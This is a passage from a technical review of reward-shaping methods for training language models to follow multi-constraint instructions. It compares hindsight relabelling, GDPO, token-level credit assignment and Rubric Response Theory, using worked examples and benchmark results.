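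The preference between instructions is also weaker than it looks when no response fully succeeds. In the batch above, every response to the original instruction has the same advantage of −0.58, including failures that HiR does not reuse. As with plain REINFORCE++, equal pushes away from all of the policy's responses cancel on average, which leaves only the positive push on A after the shortened instruction. HiR then mainly teaches the policy to follow shorter instructions, and progress on the full one depends on how well that skill carries over.

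### How much relabelling helped

On the MulDimIF benchmark, HiR raised Llama-3.2-3B's rate of full success from 35.8% to 84.9%, while the averaged reward raised it to 77.6%. Most of the 49-point gain therefore came from reinforcement learning on suitable data, and HiR scored 7.3 points higher than averaging.

HiR scored higher than the averaged reward on all seven benchmarks with all three models. To test HiR's way of choosing failures, Zhang and colleagues also trained versions that reused randomly chosen failures. The table gives the average gain over the averaged reward across the seven benchmarks, in percentage points.

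| Model | Random failures | Failures chosen by HiR |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.4 | 2.4 |

Random selection kept at least half of the gain, so relabelling itself seems to matter more than the selection formula. On MulDimIF, random selection brought Llama to 83.3%, 1.6 points below the full method. The formula still gave better results than random selection in 20 of the 21 comparisons.

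HiR also did better than the averaged reward over a wide range of starting values for $\lambda$. The width of this range is not very surprising, because $\lambda$ grows so fast that halving its starting value delays the schedule by only 14 steps.

These gains are several times larger than the difference between the all-or-nothing and averaged rewards in the same paper, and they appear with all three models. They also take less computation, because the policy generates six new responses per instruction instead of eight. But without repeated training runs, the gains of one or two points from choosing failures carefully could be due to chance.

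The experiments don't separate the effect of relabelling from the effect of easier instructions. Every shortened instruction is easier than the original, and Prakash and Buvanesh found that suitable easier problems alone can get training started. A fair comparison would train on equally short instructions with newly written responses. None of the three models started near zero either, so the results don't show whether HiR can help a model that never succeeds.

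### From robot goals to written constraints

Relabelling failures is an older idea in reinforcement learning, introduced by Andrychowicz and colleagues in 2017 as Hindsight Experience Replay. It was designed for agents that get a reward only when they reach a stated goal. For example, a robot may push an object to the wrong place. The method stores the attempt a second time with the place the object reached as its goal, which turns the failure into a correct example of reaching that place.

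The robot's original goal is replaced with another of the same kind, whereas HiR can only remove constraints. If a notice has 130 words when the limit was under 100, HiR deletes the limit, so the model can't learn anything about length from the new pair. If the limit were instead replaced with "under 150 words", the model could still learn about counting words. Replacement would also suit the graph puzzles of Prakash and Buvanesh better than deletion, because there would be no puzzle without a destination, while a valid path to the wrong tip solves the same puzzle with a different destination.

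### What relabelling leaves out

If no response ever meets a constraint, HiR deletes that constraint every time. For example, if the policy never writes in a friendly tone, every shortened instruction leaves out the tone, and no rewarded example contains a friendly notice. The averaged reward has the same problem, because a verdict that is always 0 never makes one response score higher than another. The policy would need examples from elsewhere, or easier tasks on which it sometimes gets the tone right.

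Relabelling also rewards a failed response only for the constraints it met, never directly for meeting the whole list. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these examples may teach a model to handle only part of an instruction, not to satisfy all of it. If a policy meets each of ten constraints half the time, independently, the best two of six responses meet about seven and six of them. The shortened instructions get longer as the policy improves, which works like a curriculum. But to get from nine constraints to ten, the policy still needs a full success or skills that carry over from shorter lists.

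Carry-over is least likely when constraints interfere with each other. Anand and Chattaraj's model never combined exactly five bullet points with a section on assumptions, although the two are compatible. HiR would reward that model for meeting one constraint or the other in separate examples, but never for meeting both in the same response.

The judge's errors can also enter the new examples. If the judge wrongly passes a missed constraint, HiR keeps that constraint in the shortened instruction and rewards the response for meeting it. If the judge wrongly passes 5% of missed constraints, a response that misses three has a 14% chance of at least one such error. Under the all-or-nothing reward, the response would earn nothing unless the judge wrongly passed all three. Wrongly failing a met constraint does less harm, because HiR only drops a requirement it could have kept.

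HiR needs instructions that can be split into a task and separate constraints, and Zhang and colleagues built their training set that way. Most programming problems don't have this form. Their unit tests all check one specification, so deleting the tests a program failed does not leave a sensible problem that the program solves. Temporary partial credit is easier to apply to such tasks, although it can still leave a model without a single success, as it did on the PREPEND puzzles.

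## Telling apart responses with the same average

HiR distinguishes A from B by writing a separate instruction for each. Other methods keep the same instruction but change how they convert the verdicts into advantages. GDPO and Rubric Response Theory still give each response one number, so they can rank one above the other but can't identify what to fix in either. *Rubrics to Tokens* gives different credit to different parts of a response.

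### Normalising each constraint before adding

Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA introduced GDPO in January 2026 to address a flaw in how GRPO handles summed rewards. Suppose a group has two responses, each scored on two yes-or-no rewards, and the first response earns neither. If the second earns one, the totals are 0 and 1, and if it earns both, they are 0 and 2. GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 in both cases, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in scale.

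GDPO normalises each reward within the group first and adds the results afterwards. For verdicts, the sum for response $j$ is

$$A_j=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{v_{ij}-m_i}{s_i},$$

where $v_{ij}$ is the response's verdict on constraint $i$, and $m_i$ and $s_i$ are the group's mean and standard deviation on that constraint. A constraint on which the whole group agrees adds nothing. GDPO then normalises the sums over the training batch, which changes their scale but not their order. Before that last step, totals of 0 and 1 give −0.71 and 0.71, and totals of 0 and 2 give −1.41 and 1.41.

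Dropping GRPO's division by the standard deviation has the same effect here, giving advantages of ±0.5 and ±1. In a group of two, every constraint on which the responses differ has the same standard deviation, so GDPO's sum is proportional to the difference in the number of constraints met. Two responses that meet the same number of constraints still tie.

### Which way the ties break

Liu and colleagues say GDPO also preserves differences between responses with equal totals, but in their example, the group of three described earlier, the two normalised rewards cancel. The same happens in any group where two equally weighted yes-or-no rewards give every response the same total. If the total is 1, one reward is 1 whenever the other is 0, and if the total is 0 or 2, neither reward varies between responses.

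GDPO can break ties when there are three or more constraints. Suppose responses 1 and 2 meet only the first constraint, response 3 only the second, and response 4 only the third. Each response's average is one third, so GRPO gives no gradient. The table shows the values that GDPO adds up for each response.

| Response | First constraint | Second | Third | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.13 |
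| 2 | 0.87 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.13 |
| 3 | −0.87 | 1.50 | −0.50 | 0.13 |
| 4 | −0.87 | −0.50 | 1.50 | 0.13 |

Responses 3 and 4 rank higher because each met a constraint that no other response met. Meeting a constraint rather than missing it is worth $1/s_i$, which is 2 if one response in four meets it and 1.73 if two do. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, prove that, in general, GDPO weights each reward on each prompt by the inverse of its standard deviation within the group. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) likewise describes the method as "a form of implicit reward weighting".

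GDPO doesn't always break ties in favour of the response with the rarer success, though. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no verdict is largest when half the group passes and shrinks as the share moves towards none or all, so a constraint that three responses in four meet has the same weight, 2, as one that only one in four meets. In the lift repair group, three of the four notices are short enough, three have the phone number, three avoid bullet points, and only two are friendly. GDPO's sums are −1.37 for A, −1.63 for B, 0.63 for C and 2.37 for D, so A and B no longer tie. B has the friendly tone, the hardest constraint for this group, but it scores lower than A because it missed two constraints that every other notice met.

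The effect grows with group size. In groups of four, the weights differ by only 15%, so Olaleye and colleagues consider the reweighting important mainly for continuous rewards. In groups of 16, a constraint that only one response meets, or only one misses, has about twice the weight of a constraint that eight meet.

### Whether to favour unusual verdicts

A developer who cares equally about all the constraints has no reason to want A above B. One who wants full successes has a reason to favour constraints that the policy seldom meets, but GDPO favours them only when their success rate is far below one half. For the earlier policy, which meets nine constraints 95% of the time and a tenth 50% of the time, the all-or-nothing reward gives the hard constraint 1.9 times the weight of each easy one. In very large groups, GDPO instead gives each easy constraint 2.3 times the weight of the hard one.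 This ratio is about 1.3 in groups of eight, because all eight responses often meet an easy constraint, which then adds nothing.

Rare passes are also the most likely to be wrong. If the policy meets a constraint 2% of the time and the judge gets 5% of verdicts wrong, about 70% of the passes are mistakes. A lone pass in a group of eight still adds 2.47 to the response's sum, whether or not the verdict is correct.

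Later methods adjust the weights. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) multiplies each normalised reward by a factor that depends on how saturated the reward is, and reduces to GDPO when every factor is 1. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) combines a primary reward with an auxiliary one so that the auxiliary reward can't raise a response that does poorly on the primary reward above one that does well on it. This suits a checklist with one essential item, but doesn't help choose between A and B when all items matter equally.

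### What GDPO's experiments measured

Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO on three kinds of task. In tool calling, one reward scored the correctness of the call from −3 to 3 and the other checked its format. In mathematics, the model was rewarded for a correct answer and for a response of at most 4,000 tokens. In code, it was rewarded for the share of tests passed, for length if the program passed every test, and in some runs for code that ran without errors. The table gives percentages, with the code results averaged over four benchmarks.

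| Experiment | Measure | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Accuracy | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| | Correct format | 76.3 | 80.7 |
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5-3B | Accuracy | 39.2 | 40.9 |
| | Correct format | 81.6 | 82.2 |
| AIME mathematics, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Accuracy | 23.1 | 29.4 |
| | Over the length limit | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| AIME mathematics, DeepSeek-R1-7B | Accuracy | 50.2 | 53.1 |
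| | Over the length limit | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| Code, two rewards, DeepSeek-R1-7B | Tests passed | 60.9 | 63.4 |
| Code, three rewards, DeepSeek-R1-7B | Tests passed | 61.9 | 62.0 |

The tool-calling figures are averages of five training runs, so they are more reliable than most results in this literature. The largest gain in the table, on AIME with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, is partly due to GRPO making the model worse. The model scored 29.8 before training. GDPO preserved that accuracy, while GRPO lost some of it and began to deteriorate after about 400 steps.

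Across three models and five mathematics benchmarks, GDPO was more accurate in 10 of 15 comparisons and tied in one, but it had fewer over-length responses in all 15. GDPO's weights can explain this pattern. In the training curves for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, almost all responses were soon within the length limit. If 15 responses in a group of 16 are within the limit and 8 are correct, GDPO gives length about twice the weight of correctness, so training pushes strongly against the last few over-length responses.

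Breaking ties can't explain GDPO's most consistent win. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues gave the length reward only to correct answers. A response could earn nothing, the correctness reward alone, or both rewards, so the possible totals were 0, 1 and 2, and no two combinations had the same total. GDPO still did better than GRPO on all five benchmarks, in both accuracy and length. On AIME, GDPO scored 57.7% and GRPO 53.3%, and 12.3% of GDPO's responses exceeded the length limit, compared with 29.2% of GRPO's. The code experiments had practically no such ties either.

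The gain in tests passed also disappeared when a third reward, for running without errors, was added. This reward lowered the share of tests passed by 1.4 points with GDPO but raised it by 1.0 with GRPO. One explanation is that separate normalisation keeps a harder reward from outweighing an easy one, even when the developer would accept that. GDPO programs did have fewer errors.

When Ye and colleagues replaced separate normalisation with plain GRPO in image captioning, a score for correctness and completeness fell from 52.0 to 38.0, below the untrained model's 43.3. They attribute the drop to the loss of fine distinctions between captions. But their three rewards were continuous and would rarely tie exactly, so separate normalisation is at least as likely to have helped by balancing the rewards better.

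Verma tried four GDPO-style variants, one of which used five separate reward channels. None beat a single reward in which the other components counted only if the response was correct. Verma concludes that normalising every channel diluted the signal for correctness. One of the four variants ran out of memory and another was unstable, so implementation problems may partly explain the results.

None of these experiments normalised each checklist verdict separately. Even in the code runs, GDPO used the share of tests passed as a single reward, so two programs that passed different halves of the tests still got the same reward.

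### Removing conflict or correlation

GDPO's normalised verdicts can still cancel when they are added. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GD²PO*, treat this as a conflict and drop the responses that suffer from it. Their strict rule discards any response that is above the group's mean on one reward and below it on another. Their looser rule keeps a response if enough of its credit survives the cancellation, as measured by

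$$\frac{\left|\sum_i w_iA_i\right|}{\sum_i\left|w_iA_i\right|},$$

where $A_i$ is the response's normalised advantage on reward $i$ and $w_i$ is the reward's weight.

They report gains over GDPO in tool calling and in balancing helpfulness with safety, but both rules fit checklists badly. In the lift repair group, the strict rule would keep only D, since the other three notices are each above the mean on some constraints and below it on others. The looser measure is 0.41 for A, 0.37 for B and 0.27 for C, so C would be dropped first, even though it missed only one constraint. On a long checklist, nearly every partial success has a similar mix of scores above and below the mean, so the filter would bring back much of the sparsity that partial credit was meant to remove.

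Correlated constraints cause a different problem, because adding their rewards counts the variation they share more than once. Olaleye and colleagues remove the correlation before adding the rewards. For two rewards with weights $a>b$, this makes the smaller weight negative when their correlation exceeds $2ab/(a^2+b^2)$, which is 0.55 for weights of 1 and 0.3. In a mathematics run where the correctness and format rewards were almost identical, the model learned to break the format, and the format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13. In tool calling with three rewards, the method raised the training reward by 3.8% over GDPO, but accuracy on held-out tasks did not improve.

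### Credit for single tokens

*Rubrics to Tokens* keeps the usual response-level advantage and adds a second one that varies within the response. It works as follows:

1. A discriminator, which is a separate network of 3 or 4 billion parameters, reads the response and one constraint and gives each token a relevance between 0 and 1.
2. The verdict sets the sign. Relevant tokens get positive rewards if the response meets the constraint and negative ones if it doesn't.
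3. The method subtracts the mean of these rewards over the tokens of that response and divides by their standard deviation.
4. It averages the results over all the constraints, halves them, and adds them to the response-level advantage.

To train the discriminator, the researchers had a strong language model mark the relevant passages in responses that met or broke a constraint. They made some of the failing responses by asking a model to break one constraint with as few changes as possible, and others by hiding a constraint from the model that wrote the response.

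Suppose four of the 100 tokens in notice A are bullet marks. If the discriminator gives the bullets a relevance of 1 and every other token 0, the token rewards are −1 and 0, with a mean of −0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.196. After normalisation, the bullets get −4.90 and the other tokens 0.20. With four constraints and a weight of one half, this constraint contributes −0.61 to each bullet and 0.03 to every other token.

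The contribution doesn't depend on the other responses, so the model gets a signal even from a group in which every response scores zero. It can also learn from a constraint that every response breaks, which it can't do with averaging or HiR. But the token advantages within each response sum to zero, so a notice that fails every constraint gets the same total as one that misses a single constraint. Only the response-level advantage can favor the better notice, and it is zero when every response in the group scores zero.

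Token-level credit also depends on some tokens being more relevant than others. If every token is equally relevant, as with an instruction to write in capitals, the normalised rewards are all zero. When a response omits something, there is no token to penalise. In one of the paper's examples, a response had to start with "My Answer:" but left out "My", and the relevance scores collapsed across the whole output. For notice B, the discriminator could not link the missing phone number to any token. Dividing by the standard deviation during normalisation adds another risk, because it gives tiny, meaningless differences in relevance as much influence as a clear violation.

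### Gains from token-level credit

*Rubrics to Tokens* reports average gains of 2.50 percentage points in full success and 1.64 in the share of constraints met over the same response-level reward alone. The method did better in all 24 comparisons of full success, which come from six pairs of training runs. If it made no difference, it would do better in all six pairs by chance only once in 64 times.

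The gain in full success was 1.85 points with the all-or-nothing reward and 3.16 with the averaged one. The second figure includes the unstable averaged run of Llama-3.2-3B, which was a weak baseline. Without that comparison, the overall gain is 2.07 points. The experiments used the HiR prompts for training but did not compare the method with HiR.

An experiment with Qwen3-4B and the all-or-nothing reward tested whether the discriminator's choices mattered. The table shows the rate of full success for each way of weighting the tokens. Uniform weights have no effect after normalisation, so that row is ordinary GRPO. The "simple labels" row uses a discriminator trained on passages that a language model picked without detailed guidelines.

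| Token weights | IFEval | IFBench | MulDimIF | AdvancedIF | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 70.4 | 33.0 | 61.8 | 46.5 | 52.9 |
| Uniform | 83.0 | 33.0 | 74.3 | 47.3 | 59.4 |
| Discriminator, simple labels | 85.0 | 31.0 | 75.1 | 46.2 | 59.3 |
| Discriminator, full method | 85.2 | 34.7 | 76.8 | 47.5 | 61.0 |

Random weights left the model 13 points below its starting score on IFEval. They favor no direction, so they should have almost no effect on the average update, and the damage presumably came from noise. This supports the earlier point that credit can do harm even when it is unbiased, though random numbers on every token are a much harsher test than tied scores. The discriminator trained on simple labels did no better on average than uniform weights, so the benefit depends on how well the discriminator locates the relevant tokens.

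The weight of one half also seems to matter, since it gave the best average of the values tested on Qwen3-4B, and results declined as the token-level part grew. The researchers attribute this to a strong token-level signal overcorrecting single tokens to the detriment of the whole response. In another test, they normalised the token rewards over all the responses in a group, which retains some comparison between responses. Normalising within each response gave more full successes in 11 of 12 comparisons, perhaps because long responses dominate the shared mean and standard deviation.

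Running the discriminator added 8.5% to the GPU hours of a training run, not counting the cost of labelling its data and training it.

### Credit up to the supporting sentence

Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V-Rubrics*, combine separate normalisation with token-level credit to train a model that answers questions about images. A judge checks each item of a rubric and quotes the sentence that supports its verdict. The item then affects only the tokens up to the end of that sentence. For token $t$, the advantage is

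$$A_t=\alpha\,z(R_{\text{ans}})+(1-\alpha)\sum_j\rho_j\,z(v_j)\,M_{j,t}.$$

Here $z$ is normalisation within the group, $R_{\text{ans}}$ is 1 for a correct final answer, $\rho_j$ is the weight of item $j$, and $\alpha$ balances the answer against the rubric. $M_{j,t}$ is 1 for tokens up to the end of the sentence the judge quoted and 0 after it. If that sentence can't be found in the response, the item affects every token.

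The cut-off makes sense because later words can't have caused an earlier sentence. It also gives the opening of the response a share of the credit, unlike a method that rewards only the relevant tokens. V-Rubrics compares responses on each item, so its training signal can reflect which one did better on that item. But an item gives no gradient when all the responses score the same on it, so V-Rubrics, unlike *Rubrics to Tokens*, can't use a constraint that the whole group fails.

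In the test by Tian and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 66.25 on four benchmark scores after training on final answers alone. Adding the rubric as a single number per response raised the average to 67.74, and keeping the rubric items separate and applying the cut-off raised it to 68.04. Most of the gain therefore came from adding the rubric. The last 0.30 points came from separating the items and applying the cut-off together, and are too small to credit to either change, especially without repeated runs.

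### Estimating quality from the pattern of verdicts

Rubric Response Theory (RRT), from Yazdani and colleagues, applies the exam model described earlier. A small network predicts each criterion's difficulty and discrimination from the prompt and the criterion itself. The exam model then uses these predictions to estimate a response's quality from its verdicts, and this estimate is the response's reward in GRPO. After each training step, the network learns from the new verdicts, so its predictions stay current as the policy improves.

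When responses have the same average, the Gaussian curve that RRT uses gives more weight to surprising verdicts, much as GDPO does. Take two criteria that discriminate equally well and have difficulties 0 and 2, where 0 is the average quality and the prior has a variance of 1. A response that meets only the harder criterion gets an estimated quality of 0.62, and one that meets only the easier criterion gets 0.43. If the difficulties are 0 and −2, the order reverses, with −0.62 for the response that meets only the harder criterion and −0.43 for the other, because failing a very easy criterion is strong evidence of low quality.

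This reasoning assumes that all the criteria measure one quality, which is doubtful for the lift repair notice. Yazdani and colleagues checked the assumption by hiding one verdict at a time and predicting it from the response's other verdicts. Given one response that met the hidden criterion and one that didn't, RRT ranked the one that met it higher 65.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. So the criteria have something in common, but each also measures a good deal that the others don't. The plain average of the other verdicts also scored 65.8%, so by this test RRT's more elaborate weighting ranks responses to the same prompt no better than averaging does.

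In the main experiment, Qwen3.5-4B nevertheless met more criteria after RRT training than after GRPO training on weighted points, by 1.7 percentage points averaged over four datasets. This is surprising because the weighted-points reward trains almost directly for this measure. But the difference was −0.2 percentage points for Qwen3.5-2B and 0.1 for Llama-3.1-8B, and each figure comes from a single training run.

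Broken ties are unlikely to explain the gain. In groups of eight responses, RRT reduced the share of tied pairs from 5.8% to 3.6% on medical prompts and only from 20.6% to 19.1% on science prompts. Yazdani and colleagues also tested the same formula with difficulties taken from measured pass rates and all criteria treated as equally discriminating. The model did about as well as it did with weighted points. If the gain is real, it probably comes from what the network learns by reading the criteria.

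The same predictions can also reduce the amount of judging needed, because they help identify the criteria that would be most informative about the responses. When the judge checked only half of the criteria, selected this way, RRT came within 0.1 points of GRPO with full judging. GRPO lost 2.3 points when the judge checked a random half. On medical and science prompts, the selection roughly halved judging time and shortened each training step by 24% to 29%.
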